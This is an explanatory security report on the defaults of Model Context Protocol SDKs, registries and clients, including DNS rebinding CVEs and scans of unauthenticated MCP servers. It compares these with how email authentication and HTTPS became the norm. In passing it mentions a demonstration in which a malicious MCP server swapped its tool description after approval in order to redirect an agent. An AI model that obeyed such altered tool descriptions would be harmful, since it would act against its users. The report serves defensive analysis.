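The Python SDK's page on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python packages, includes an example titled "A server in 15 lines". The server offers a greeting and a tool that adds two numbers, with no access control. It hardly needs any, because the SDK uses stdio by default, which opens no network port. The first tutorial in the Model Context Protocol documentation for TypeScript builds a weather server that also uses stdio.

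When a developer switches the Python server to HTTP, it listens at 127.0.0.1 (localhost) by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Running your server*. Localhost accepts connections only from the same machine, while 0.0.0.0 would accept them from every network the machine is on. The SDK therefore applies by default what the specification only recommends, with a SHOULD, for local servers.

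According to the Model Context Protocol guide to authorization in the Python SDK, a login needs two pieces: settings that name the authorization server, and a verifier, the code that decides whether a token is valid. If the developer supplies only one, the SDK raises an error and the server doesn't start. If the developer supplies neither, the server starts without an error and answers requests from anyone.

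A finished login can also be weaker than the specification requires. Servers must check that a token is meant for them, but if the developer leaves out the setting for this check, the Python SDK gives a warning and skips it. Version 3.0 will turn the check on by default. It isn't on already because some login systems, including Auth0 and Microsoft's Entra, put their own identifier in the token instead of the server's address, so an automatic comparison would reject valid tokens. Developers who use those systems have to write the check into their verifier. The guide's example turns the setting on, so developers who copy it get the check.

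In the specification, the maintainers only warn developers to verify the records of unfinished work that servers hand to clients. The Python SDK is stricter and seals these records with a random key. Model Context Protocol's *Deploy & scale* gives the example of a tool that issues a refund once a person has confirmed it. If a caller alters the record, returns it with a different amount or waits more than ten minutes, the SDK refuses the request without running the refund tool. Operators who run several copies of a server must give them all the same key, or valid requests will fail too.

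| Choice | Specification | Python SDK, if the developer sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Address of a local HTTP server | SHOULD be localhost | Localhost |
| Login | OPTIONAL | None |
| Token meant for this server, once there is a login | MUST check | No check before version 3.0 |
| Record of unfinished work | Developers should verify it, by any method | Sealed, and valid for ten minutes |
| Origin header | MUST check | Checked on localhost since version 1.23.0 |

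### A check against hostile web pages

The last row of the table has the most instructive history. Browsers normally stop a web page from reading what other sites send back. In DNS rebinding, an attacker gets around this by changing the address behind the page's own domain name to 127.0.0.1. The browser then treats the visitor's machine as part of the attacker's site and lets the page communicate with any server listening there. Each request still carries the attacker's domain name in the Host header, so a local server can defend itself fairly simply by refusing requests that are not addressed to localhost.

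The Model Context Protocol text of November 25, 2025 required servers to check the Origin header for this reason. A week later, advisories reported that both main SDKs shipped with the protection off by default. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) covers the Python SDK, and OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) covers the TypeScript SDK before version 1.24.0. Both SDKs contained the check, but developers had to know about it and turn it on. OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026), published four months after the other two, reports that the official Go SDK had the same default until version 1.4.0.

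NVD's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail*, the US government's record of the Python case, files it under "Insecure Default Initialization of Resource", meaning that the default itself was the defect. All three advisories rate the severity at 7.6 out of 10, although only servers that ran over HTTP on localhost without a login were exposed. The specification required the check with a MUST, but the project's own libraries had left it off by default.

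Since the fix, the Python SDK turns the check on automatically when a server listens on localhost and the developer has configured nothing. This protects developers who copy an example, but when a server is deployed behind a real domain name, the SDK rejects every request until someone lists the names it should accept. The client shows only a general connection error, and the cause appears as a single warning in the server's log. Glama's *MCP 1.23.x DNS Rebinding Protection Fix* reports that the new default broke deployments in containers, the packaged environments in which many companies run their software. Some developers will have turned the check off instead of listing their domain names.

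If the weather server's developer had built the web application with the SDK's defaults and put it behind a company domain name, the server would have refused requests from all their colleagues until the developer read the log. If the developer had instead passed the company's domain name as the address to listen on, the SDK would not have turned on the Host header check, and the server would have accepted every request. The Model Context Protocol's TypeScript helper for web servers also applies the check on localhost and drops it for 0.0.0.0 unless the developer lists the permitted names. The check does not replace a login in either language, because a program outside a browser can put any value in the Host header.

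The fix weakens the objection that a stricter login default would break existing deployments. SDK maintainers have already shipped a version that refuses all remote requests until the developer adds a line of configuration, and they accepted that this broke deployments. Refusing requests until the developer chooses between a login and public access would cause the same kind of disruption, though more servers would probably need changing.

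Other software makers have chosen different defaults. The third-party kit mcp-use listens on 0.0.0.0 with the rebinding check off. According to its documentation, this is safe when a proxy in front of the server does the checking. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes a product whose developers added a list of permitted hosts but set it to accept all hosts, to avoid breaking existing installations. Their server prints a warning at startup instead. At the strict end, the security company Zscaler ships its MCP server with every action that changes data switched off until the operator enables it, according to its *TLS and Hardening*.

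### How MCP Inspector got a login

Nearly every beginner encounters MCP Inspector, the testing tool whose flaw the NSA cited, because the Python and TypeScript tutorials both tell developers to open their first server in it. It has a browser page and a proxy, a helper program that can start other programs on the developer's machine. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy accepted commands from anyone who could reach it. *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), a record published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 and lists it under "Missing Authentication for Critical Function".

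The developers changed the default so that the fixed version of the MCP Inspector proxy requires authentication. The proxy generates a new random token each time it starts and prints it in the terminal, so nobody has to choose a password or set up an authorization server. In the earlier calculation, this would bring *C* close to zero.

The method suits the Inspector because the person who starts it is also the person who uses it. Applying it to a shared server is harder, but an SDK could still generate a token whenever a developer opens a server to the network without a login. The weather server's developer would have had to send the token to colleagues, which is much less trouble than setting up OAuth. The token would have kept strangers from seeing the employee list, though colleagues who had it could still have seen it.

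### How many running servers have no login

The most careful count of open servers comes from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Fudan University. The team searched two databases of internet-connected machines and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one an MCP opening message, and 7,973 replied as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that one was not an MCP server. About two in five of the 7,973 exposed their tools without authentication.

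Three other counts give higher figures, mainly because they measure something else. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported that 91.8% of the 414 servers it tested lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a login, such as an API key. The Fudan study's figure would be about 70% by the same measure. The rest of the gap may come from the samples, as Padilla drew on eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and package catalogues.

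*MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)*, an engineer's blog post (Aleinikov, 2026), reports that 53% of 8,774 hosted servers in the AllMCPs directory returned their list of tools to a caller without credentials. Some of those servers may still require a token to run a tool, so the share that strangers can use is probably lower. The sample is also limited to servers in a public directory, and people who list their servers there mostly want strangers to find them.

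*We Scanned 463 Public MCP Configs*, by the consultancy DSE Experts, examined configuration files, which tell a client where its servers are, without contacting the servers. It found that the files declared no authentication for two thirds of the remote servers they listed. But a client that uses OAuth learns about the login from the server's 401 response, so the file need not mention it. The two-thirds figure is therefore the share of entries that contain no credential, and some of those servers surely require a login. DSE Experts was more careful with its count of leaked credentials, which it cut from 145 to 27 after finding that most were placeholders such as "YOUR KEY GOES HERE".

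| Study | Sample | Method | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Sent an MCP opening message | Published May 2026 | 40.55% no authentication, 30.45% OAuth, 29.00% fixed token or API key |
| Padilla | 414 of 640 confirmed servers | Ran active security tests | July 2026 | 91.8% without OAuth |
| DSE Experts | 163 remote servers in 463 public files | Read the files | August 2026 | 109 declared no authentication |
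| Aleinikov | 8,774 hosted servers in one directory | Requested the tool list without credentials | November 30, 2026 | 53% returned it, 34% enforced OAuth, 6% used API keys |

Roughly half of the remote servers that outsiders can find seem to at least list their tools to anyone. The rise from 41% to 53% between the first and last rows does not show that things got worse, because the samples and tests differ. *518 MCP Servers Scanned*, a blog post by The Vibeish with a smaller sample, also found 41%.

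Servers that require a login can also have security flaws. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 servers with OAuth in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Flaws in Dynamic Client Registration, a method that MCP's maintainers have since deprecated, affected 96.6% of the servers. The researchers selected only servers that support that method, so the percentage is weak evidence about servers that use other methods. They also excluded 32 cases that advertised OAuth but required no authentication.

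### Open by design or by neglect

A server left open on purpose, such as one that offers public weather forecasts, looks the same from outside as one whose operator forgot to require a login. None of these studies reports what share of open servers falls into each group. The Fudan team came closest by examining a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

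Other evidence suggests that many open servers are experiments. Of 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round of tests, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, a scan by the internet-mapping company Censys, found 12,520 reachable MCP services in April 2026, 42.6% of which had exactly the same tools as at least one other. Sixty-nine were named "weather", and some of these may well be copies of the tutorial's example running on public addresses.

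Less reassuringly, Censys classified 1,056 services as direct interfaces to databases, and about 90 advertised tools with names like `run_command`. Censys read the listings but did not run any tools, so it could not tell working tools from empty templates. One server that appeared to expose a company's production keys was probably a decoy set up to attract attackers. Still, hardly anyone would deliberately offer strangers a command line on their own machine, so an open command tool is much stronger evidence of neglect than an open news feed.

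Padilla names Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces among the hosting services that give each application a public address and add no login of their own. A developer who deploys a server there, even just to test it, puts it on the public internet.

### What a client asks before a call

Even a server with perfect login security will carry out a harmful call if the user's own client sends it. The specification only recommends that a person be able to refuse a call, so the client's maker decides whether the client asks each time, remembers an earlier answer or runs calls automatically.

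Asking each time gives the user the most control in theory, but a user who has approved forty forecasts will probably not read the forty-first request closely. Remembered approval is more convenient, and its safety depends on what the client remembers. If the approval covers the whole weather server, it will also cover the employee tool as soon as someone adds that tool. If it covers one tool with one description, the client has to ask again when either changes. The new request would have interrupted the WhatsApp demonstration, where the malicious server replaced its description after the second use.

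A program that runs at night with nobody present has to make calls automatically, so the limits on its token have to block the calls a person would otherwise refuse.

### What directories demand

A directory could require servers to be safer before listing them. The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, does very little of this. MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* calls the registry "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. These categories don't cover an open server that returns customer records.

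The registry does verify names. A publisher must prove control of a GitHub account, domain or website before using the matching name, which makes it harder to pose as a well-known company. The Model Context Protocol page on the registry says that others are expected to scan server code, and that marketplaces reusing the registry's data are expected to add their own checks and ratings. Model Context Protocol's *Introducing the MCP Registry* says that companies with strict security requirements are expected to run private registries. This division of labor is reasonable if someone downstream does the checking. But GitHub's own MCP registry validates only the format of an entry and the uniqueness of its name, according to the login company Descope.

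Anthropic's directory for Claude goes further, since servers must meet its security and safety standards and Anthropic may still reject those that do. However, Anthropic's *What is MCP?* requires OAuth only if the server needs authentication. This principle is right because it admits servers that need no login, such as a weather forecast or a library catalogue. How well it works depends on who decides whether a server needs authentication, and on whether anyone reviews that decision after the developer adds a tool.

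Servers with an official badge seem to have somewhat better login security. In Aleinikov's data, 44% of official servers enforced OAuth, compared with 34% of community servers. The badge may not be the cause, since established companies are more likely both to seek one and to have a login system already.

### Whether a client maker could refuse open servers

A maker of a popular AI application has more power over public servers than any directory, because it can refuse to connect. In the earlier calculation, a client that brought in just over 4% of a server's value made a login worthwhile at launch. Several companies could probably bring in that much for many public servers. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it makes Claude, runs a directory and employs half of MCP's Core Maintainers.

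Detecting open servers would be fairly easy, because a client's first request in MCP's normal login sequence already shows whether the server responds with a 401. For servers that use an API key, the client would have to send one request without the key. Some servers may list their tools openly and protect only the calls. A client that checked only the list would wrongly reject such a server, so it would be better to warn the user only after a tool has run without a token.

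A complete refusal would cut the client off from about 41% of the servers in the Fudan sample and up to 53% of those in AllMCPs. The loss in actual use would be smaller, since many of these servers are demonstrations that nobody depends on. But it would include useful public services with nothing to protect, which users could quickly reach through a competitor's application. A client that refuses by default but lets the user or the company's administrator admit particular servers as public would lose much less. It would also record which servers someone had considered and left open, information missing from all the scans.

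Some developers would respond by advertising a login without properly enforcing it. This already happens, intentionally or not, as in the 32 cases that advertised OAuth but required no credentials. A client could catch the crudest cases by sending an invalid token and checking that the server rejects it. To test whether a server checks that each token was issued for it, the client would need a valid token for another server.

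Many connections would fall outside such a rule. Local servers on stdio have no network login to check, developers who build their own client with an SDK can connect to anything, and intruders don't need an approved application.

Public pressure from directories and scans doesn't reach the operator of a company's internal server. A rule in the client would, provided the staff use that client and the administrator hasn't made an exception. If the staff of the company with the exposed customer database had used such a client, it would have refused to connect on the first day, and someone would have had to ask why. But a company that finds the rule inconvenient can switch to its own agent, and large companies are the most able to do this.

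### The reply from companies with gateways

Many companies put a gateway in front of their servers and would say that they therefore don't need the protocol, the SDK or the client to be strict. A gateway can require a company login for a server that has none, and block tools that the company has not approved. Some gateways quarantine every new server until an operator approves it, which replaces MCP's permissive default with a restrictive one inside that company. Chi (2026) writes in *State of MCP, mid-2026 snapshot* that deployments behind gateways dominate production. This claim deserves some caution because Chi's company, Archestra, sells a gateway. The Fudan study indirectly supports it, since strict corporate access controls forced the exclusion of 316 of the 1,118 servers considered for in-depth testing.

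Chi also reports that authentication has largely converged on OAuth, which seems to conflict with scans that find it on only about a third of servers. Both can be true if companies with gateways secure their production servers while everyone else deploys with the SDK's defaults. In that case, gateways mostly protect organizations that already have a security team.

Even there, it works only if callers cannot bypass it. The weather server's operator would have had to block direct connections to the server's address, and somebody would first have had to tell the operator that the server existed. The developer who moved the server to HTTP for a few colleagues had little reason to mention it to the operator.

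## How mailbox providers made email authentication a condition of delivery

Email began with an even looser default than MCP. For decades, anyone who ran a mail server could send a message under anyone else's address, and the receiving server had no reliable way to tell. Engineers later added three optional checks. Many domain owners ignored them until Google, Yahoo and Microsoft began rejecting mail from large senders who had not set them up.

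### Three checks on a sender

Mail servers pass messages to each other using SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), which dates from 1982. Each message has two sender addresses: the envelope address, where failed messages are returned, and the From address, which is the only one most readers see. SMTP lets the sender write anything in either. According to *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015), email gained authentication "only as an afterthought".

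With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the network addresses that may send its mail in the DNS. The receiver looks up the list for the domain on the envelope and checks whether the address of the machine delivering the message is on it.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the domain owner publishes a public key in the DNS, and the sending server signs each message with the matching private key. The signature includes the signer's domain. The receiver fetches that domain's key and uses it to check that the signed parts of the message haven't changed.

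Neither check involves the From line, so an attacker can pass both with their own domain. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) addresses this with a test called alignment, in which the receiver compares the domain that passed SPF or DKIM with the domain on the From line. A message needs an aligned pass from only one of the two checks. Strict alignment requires the domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment requires only that they belong to the same organization's domain, as mail.clinic.example and clinic.example do. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, states that nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient.

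Suppose a clinic emails a bill to a patient, and an attacker sends the same patient a fake one. Both messages show billing@clinic.example on the From line.

| Step | Genuine bill | Forged bill |
|---|---|---|
| Domain on the envelope | mail.clinic.example | attacker.example |
| SPF | Passes, because the clinic listed this machine | Passes, because the attacker listed their own machine |
| DKIM | Passes for clinic.example | Passes for attacker.example |
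| Alignment with the From line | Yes | No |
| DMARC result | Pass | Fail |

If the attacker had put clinic.example on the envelope as well, SPF would have failed, because the attacker's machine is not on the clinic's list. To sign as the clinic, the attacker would need the clinic's private key.

A pass proves only that the domain's owner authorized the message. An attacker who registers clinic-billing.example can pass all three checks without forging anything.

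### Why so many owners stopped at "none"

The receiver's handling of the forged bill depends partly on a policy that the clinic publishes in its DMARC record, a single line in the DNS:

`v=DMARC1; p=none; rua=mailto:reports@clinic.example`

The `p` tag sets one of three policies, and the `rua` tag gives an address for reports. With "none", the owner states no preference, and receivers must not change how they handle mail because of the policy. With "quarantine", the owner declares failing mail suspicious, and receivers typically put it in the spam folder. With "reject", the owner declares failure a clear sign that someone is misusing the domain, and receivers may refuse the message. If the owner gives a report address but no policy, receivers treat the record as "none", so the default in the DMARC specification is permissive.

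Starting at "none" is sensible because the clinic may have forgotten that an outside company sends its newsletters, or that an old server in one department sends appointment reminders. That mail could disappear under "reject", but under "none" it arrives as before, and receivers' daily reports show the clinic which machines are sending in its name. Herr and Levine write that an owner may need many months of reports to be sure of having found every sender.

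After that, the owner has little incentive to move to a stricter policy, because a forged bill mostly harms the patient who pays it, while a lost reminder harms the clinic. A domain at "none" gets almost no benefit from DMARC without reports, yet many owners don't collect them. In August 2026 a scan by the email security company Palisade found no report address in 20.7% of DMARC records, according to its chief executive (Chenard, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*).

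In 2015 Durumeric and colleagues found a DMARC policy for only 1.1% of more than 700,000 mail servers, although the largest providers already authenticated their mail. Adoption is much higher now. Most current counts come from companies that sell DMARC services and benefit from alarming numbers, but anyone can check the DNS records. Palisade scanned leading web domains, EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the top 1.8 million, and DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers about 5.5 million. A domain owner "enforces" DMARC by publishing a policy of "quarantine" or "reject".

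| Scan in 2026 | Domains | Publish a record | Enforce | Stay at "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard | 99,300 | 58.1% | 37.2% | 20.9% |
| EasyDMARC | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| DMARCguard | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% | 17.6% |

The last two columns are shares of all domains scanned. In the two larger samples, most owners who publish a record do not enforce it. Among the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, EasyDMARC found that 95% had a record and more than 80% enforced it. Having a security team and a famous name to protect seems to help. Chenard points out that the owner has to publish the policy, whichever company runs the mailboxes.

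SPF is more common. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 56.5% of 12 million domains. But receivers historically did little to enforce SPF, and Herr and Levine write that many domain owners therefore published lists covering very large ranges of addresses. Such a list passes a check for an SPF record but authorizes many machines the owner knows nothing about.

### What Yahoo's strict policy did to mailing lists

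In April 2014, Yahoo moved yahoo.com straight to the strictest policy, "reject", because attackers were forging its users' addresses. AOL did the same later that month. Providers that followed the policy refused forged mail, as both companies intended, but they also refused a lot of genuine mail.

Suppose a Yahoo user posts to a gardening mailing list. The list's server sends the message to every subscriber, with the user's Yahoo address still on the From line.

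1. SPF can pass only for the list's own domain, which doesn't align with yahoo.com.
2. The list has added a footer or a tag in the subject line, which breaks Yahoo's DKIM signature.
3. The message fails DMARC, and a subscriber's provider rejects it because of Yahoo's policy.
4. The list software takes the rejection for a dead mailbox and eventually unsubscribes the person who should have received the message.

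A Gmail user could therefore be unsubscribed from a mailing list because a Yahoo user had posted to it, even though neither the subscriber nor the volunteer running the list had changed anything.

List operators worked around the problem themselves, with some inconvenience to readers. According to Herr and Levine, mailing list software now rewrites the From line, either replacing the address with the list's own or changing bob@example.com to something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. They call these workarounds "far from ideal" but firmly established. Developers have spent a decade on methods that would leave the From line unchanged, but none has become widely used.

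The underlying problem, John Levine wrote on the blog jl.ly (2015), is that each new email security scheme is based on a model of how mail works and does well only on mail that fits it. SPF suits a message that goes directly from the sender's server to the recipient's, but not one that someone relays or sends through a third party. Yahoo's decision probably protected many people from forged mail. But Yahoo could make it alone, by editing one DNS record, and much of the repair work fell on people who had no say in it.

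### The bulk-sender rules

Mailbox providers made the next change more carefully. Google began in 2022 by requiring some form of authentication on mail to Gmail addresses. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received fell by 75%. It also announced stricter rules for 2024, with Yahoo's support.

Google's *Email sender guidelines* set these requirements from February 1, 2024:

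| Requirement | All senders | Senders of more than 5,000 messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| SPF and DKIM | Either one | Both |
| DMARC record | Not required | Required, and "none" is accepted |
| Alignment with the From line | Not required | Required for SPF or DKIM, on direct mail |
| Encrypted connection | Required | Required |
| Spam reports from users | Below 0.3% | Below 0.3% |

Google blocked the obvious ways to avoid the threshold. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, it counts mail from all subdomains toward the primary domain's total, and it permanently classifies a domain as a bulk sender if it comes close to 5,000 messages in a day even once. Yahoo's Marcel Becker gave no fixed number but advised any organization that regularly sends mass mail to consider itself a bulk sender, the email company Mailgun reports.

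Google enforced its requirements in steps, first returning temporary errors on a small portion of failing mail, with codes that identified the missing requirement. TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam* quotes Google's plan to begin rejecting mail in April 2024, again gradually. Domains that became bulk senders after the start of 2024 got a faster timetable than established ones. In November 2025 Google stepped up enforcement, with both temporary and permanent rejections. Google still penalizes a missing DMARC record less than a failed SPF or DKIM check. It slows mail from domains without a record and withholds help with delivery problems, but lists no error code for blocking that mail.

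Microsoft followed in 2025 with rules for Outlook.com and its other consumer mail services, which also apply to domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day. The original announcement, *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders*, said that Microsoft would send failing mail to the junk folder from May 5 and reject it later. Microsoft then dropped the junk-folder stage, partly to avoid confusion about why a message had landed there, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that rejections began on May 5, but a Microsoft page for mail administrators still describes the junk-folder stage, so the exact start date for rejections is a little uncertain. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* confirms that it now rejects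 such mail.

The rules appear to have worked quickly. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, that there were 265 billion fewer in 2024, and that the number of bulk senders following best practice rose by 50%. tech360.tv attributes the figures to Neil Kumaran, the Gmail manager who had announced the rules. The figures are Google's own and have no comparison group, but they are consistent with others' DNS data. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024, and EasyDMARC found that the share of top domains with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 47.7% in 2025.

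Spammers can authenticate their own domains, so spam may not fall as much as unauthenticated mail does. The rules also cover only consumer mailboxes. Google doesn't apply them to mail sent to Google Workspace accounts, which companies use.

A policy of "none" satisfied all three providers' rules. A clinic that sends bulk reminders could therefore comply without asking anyone to stop a forged bill, though a receiver's own filters might catch it. Accepting "none" was a reasonable compromise, because requiring "reject" could have repeated the mailing-list problem on a much larger scale. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from alignment for the same reason. A stricter rule can succeed where one authority controls all the senders. The US order on federal email required "reject" within a year, and DMARC adoption at the agencies it covered rose from about 14% to over 91% in eighteen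 months (*The Coverage Gap* (2026)).

### A standard that arrived after the requirement

When Google made DMARC a condition for bulk senders, DMARC was not yet an official internet standard. Its developers had published it in the RFC series as an informational document, outside the IETF's standards process. The standards-track version appeared on May 20, 2026, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports, more than two years after Google's rules took effect. It is a Proposed Standard, the first level of that track.

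The new text is in some ways more cautious than the old practice. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists SHOULD NOT publish "reject". Any that do should first spend at least a month at "none" and an equally long period at "quarantine". Receivers MUST NOT reject a message solely because of the sender's "reject" policy. If they know nothing else about the message, they must treat it as suspicious instead.

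Herr and Levine, the standard's editors, write that few receivers take any measures to protect indirect mail and that no advice in the document is likely to change that. They therefore expect many receivers to ignore the standard's MUST NOT. Google says it typically follows the sender's policy, with DMARC as one factor among several.

### STARTTLS and the missing offer of encryption

SPF, DKIM and DMARC establish who sent a message but do nothing to keep it private. SMTP sends mail as readable text by default. STARTTLS, the optional encryption between mail servers, works like this:

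1. The sending server opens an unencrypted connection.
2. The receiving server lists the features it supports, including STARTTLS.
3. The sending server asks for encryption, and the two servers encrypt everything that follows.

The second step is unencrypted, so anyone who controls part of the network can delete STARTTLS from the list. The sending server then can't tell the receiver from an old machine that lacks encryption, and it delivers the message as readable text. This downgrade works because senders prefer unprotected delivery to none.

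Durumeric and colleagues found signs of this on a large scale. In seven countries, network attackers caused more than 20% of incoming Gmail messages to arrive unencrypted. The figure was highest in Tunisia, at 96%, according to the description of a 2015 talk by Durumeric. Some of the interference probably came from firewalls that inspect mail, but the messages were just as exposed.

*SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, describes a fix that engineers proposed in a March 2016 draft and that became a standard, MTA-STS, in 2018. The owner of a receiving domain publishes a policy on a secure website, stating that its mail servers support encryption, and a short DNS record that points senders to the policy. A sending server that has fetched an enforced policy will not deliver mail without a valid encrypted connection. It also stores the policy for a set time, so an attacker has to interfere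 before the first successful lookup. Like the issuer check in MCP, MTA-STS stops the exchange when a security feature is missing, but only if the other side has already advertised that feature.

Few domain owners seem to have adopted MTA-STS. PowerDMARC (2026), a company that sells email security services, found it on less than 2% of several hundred US domains, while 95.8% had a DMARC record. The sample isn't typical, since scans of millions of domains find far fewer DMARC records, but the gap is large. A likely reason is that Google and Microsoft made DMARC, but not MTA-STS, a condition of delivery for bulk senders.

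Gmail's demand for encrypted connections doesn't remove the need for sending servers to insist on encryption too. An attacker in the middle can accept a message from the sender as readable text and then pass it to Gmail over an encrypted connection, and Gmail would detect nothing wrong. Only the sending server can prevent this, by refusing to continue without encryption.

### What carries over to agent protocols

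Google could impose its rules because about 2.5 billion people use Gmail, according to tech360.tv. A shop or newspaper that sends bulk mail needs to reach those users, so in the earlier cost model, refusal by Gmail alone easily outweighs the cost of setting up SPF and DKIM. In MCP, the makers of popular clients are the closest equivalent to Google.

A mailbox provider with hundreds of millions of users can expect senders to adapt, but none of the thousands of tool servers seems important enough to make every client maker adopt a new login method.

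Spam was also visible to the mailbox providers, who could stop it. Gmail users report unwanted messages, Google uses those reports to calculate each sender's spam rate daily, and too much spam could drive users to a competitor. But when a stranger reads the employee list on the weather server, the employees don't know, so the client maker hears no complaints. This may be the most serious obstacle, because client makers would have to accept the drawbacks of refusing servers without seeing much of the harm they prevented.

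Google's gradual rollout would be easier to copy. A client maker could begin with the most heavily used servers, as Google began with bulk senders, and give new servers less time than existing ones, whose operators have more to change. It could first send warnings that identify the missing setting, then block a small share of connections before blocking them all. Operators need these prompts because many won't follow the news. In Mailgun's survey of email senders, 36.9% were not familiar with the 2024 rules, although some of them probably sent too little mail to be affected.

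The experience with "none" suggests that client makers should be careful about what they count as compliance. If they accepted a one-line statement that a server is public, many operators would probably add the line and never look at it again. A client could make the statement expire whenever the server's list of tools changes. The weather server's operator would then have had to declare the server public again when the employee tool appeared.

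## How encryption became the default on the web

The web began with the same permissive default as email. HTTP, its basic protocol, sent every page and password as readable text unless a site's operator set up encryption, and for about two decades most operators didn't. In 2015 fewer than half of the pages people opened in Google's Chrome browser loaded over an encrypted connection. By about 2020 nearly all of them did, although no standard required existing sites to change.

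### What TLS protects

Suppose a patient opens a clinic's website over a café's Wi-Fi. With plain HTTP, whoever controls the café's network can read the page, copy any password the patient types and insert a fake payment form. TLS (Transport Layer Security) prevents this, and HTTPS is HTTP carried over TLS. A connection starts roughly like this:

1. The server sends the browser a certificate, which ties the clinic's domain name to a public key.
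2. The browser checks that the name matches and that a certification authority has signed the certificate. These authorities are organizations that the browser's maker trusts to verify who controls a domain.
3. The server proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on temporary keys.
4. Both sides encrypt everything that follows, in a way that exposes any alteration.

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting protections as confidentiality, integrity and server authentication. The café's owner can still see which site the patient visited and roughly how much data passed. TLS also does not determine who may ask a server for what. If a stranger requested the employee list from the weather server over HTTPS, TLS would encrypt the list but would not stop the server from sending it.

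### Why most sites went without it

An operator who wanted HTTPS usually had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and do both again before it expired. Helme's *The encrypted web is coming* reports that many hosting companies sold HTTPS as a "premium" extra. The site itself often needed work too, because browsers stop an HTTPS page from loading scripts over plain HTTP. A newspaper, for example, could not easily switch until its advertising suppliers had switched.

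A site that did none of this lost almost nothing, because browsers displayed its pages without a warning. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, blames technical complexity and "adverse economic incentives" for the delay. In the earlier cost model, *C* was high and *gV* was zero, because no browser blocked a site for lacking encryption.

The 2015 figure below and those after February 2017 come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), an announcement by Chrome's security team. The others come from Felt and colleagues.

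| Date | Measure | Share using HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Web traffic on one Japanese backbone link | About 20% |
| 2015 | Pages opened in Chrome | 30–45% |
| April 2016 | About a million active sites, counting those that redirect visitors to HTTPS | 5% |
| January 2017 | Web traffic on the same backbone link | About 40% |
| February 2017 | About a million active sites, same test | 10% |
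| About 2020 | Pages opened in Chrome | 95–99% |
| October 2025 | Pages opened in Chrome, public sites only | Nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac |

Counting pages gives large sites more weight. In February 2017 most desktop browsing already used HTTPS, while nine in ten of the million sites still didn't send visitors to the HTTPS version by default. Page counts also depend on how people use tabs. Felt and colleagues describe two people who each search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and visit the same nine unencrypted results. The HTTPS rate is 10% for the person who opens every result in a new tab and 50% for the one who goes back to Google between results.

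### The HTTP/2 decision

In August 2012 the IETF chartered a working group to write HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol. The group started from SPDY, an existing design by Mike Belshe and Roberto Peon whose implementations already required TLS. The group's chair, Nottingham, wrote in *Strengthening HTTP* (2014) that Belshe saw the extra speed as a "carrot" that would draw sites to encryption. Other members had uses for HTTP that they thought didn't need encryption, so the charter left open whether HTTP/2 would require it.

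In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed the scale of government surveillance. Hours before the group met in Berlin that August, its members learned of XKEYSCORE, a system that apparently let analysts search the world's internet traffic. They agreed strongly that the web needed more encryption but disagreed about how to get it. Later that month Nottingham (2013) suggested that giving browsers more power over when to encrypt would "effectively create a market", with no need for a mandate.

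By November the group had three main proposals. Browsers could encrypt connections to ordinary `http://` addresses without checking certificates, encrypt them and check certificates, or use HTTP/2 only for `https://` addresses on the open web. In an email to the group, Nottingham (2013) favored the third, which needed no change to the draft because the draft did not require browsers to support HTTP/2 for unencrypted addresses. Nottingham thought this was as close to consensus as the group would get. Bray (2013) replied that it did not match the consensus in the room or on the mailing list.

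In Zurich in January 2014, the HTTP Working Group agreed to permit HTTP/2 both with and without encryption. The *HTTPbis Working Group Interim Meeting Minutes* (2014) record that, before deciding, the group discussed a proposal to allow HTTP/2 only over TLS, which William Chan of the Chrome team would have backed "if there were any chance of that succeeding". Peon thought the specification's wording hardly mattered compared with "what clients implement", and Chan answered that the specification might influence that.

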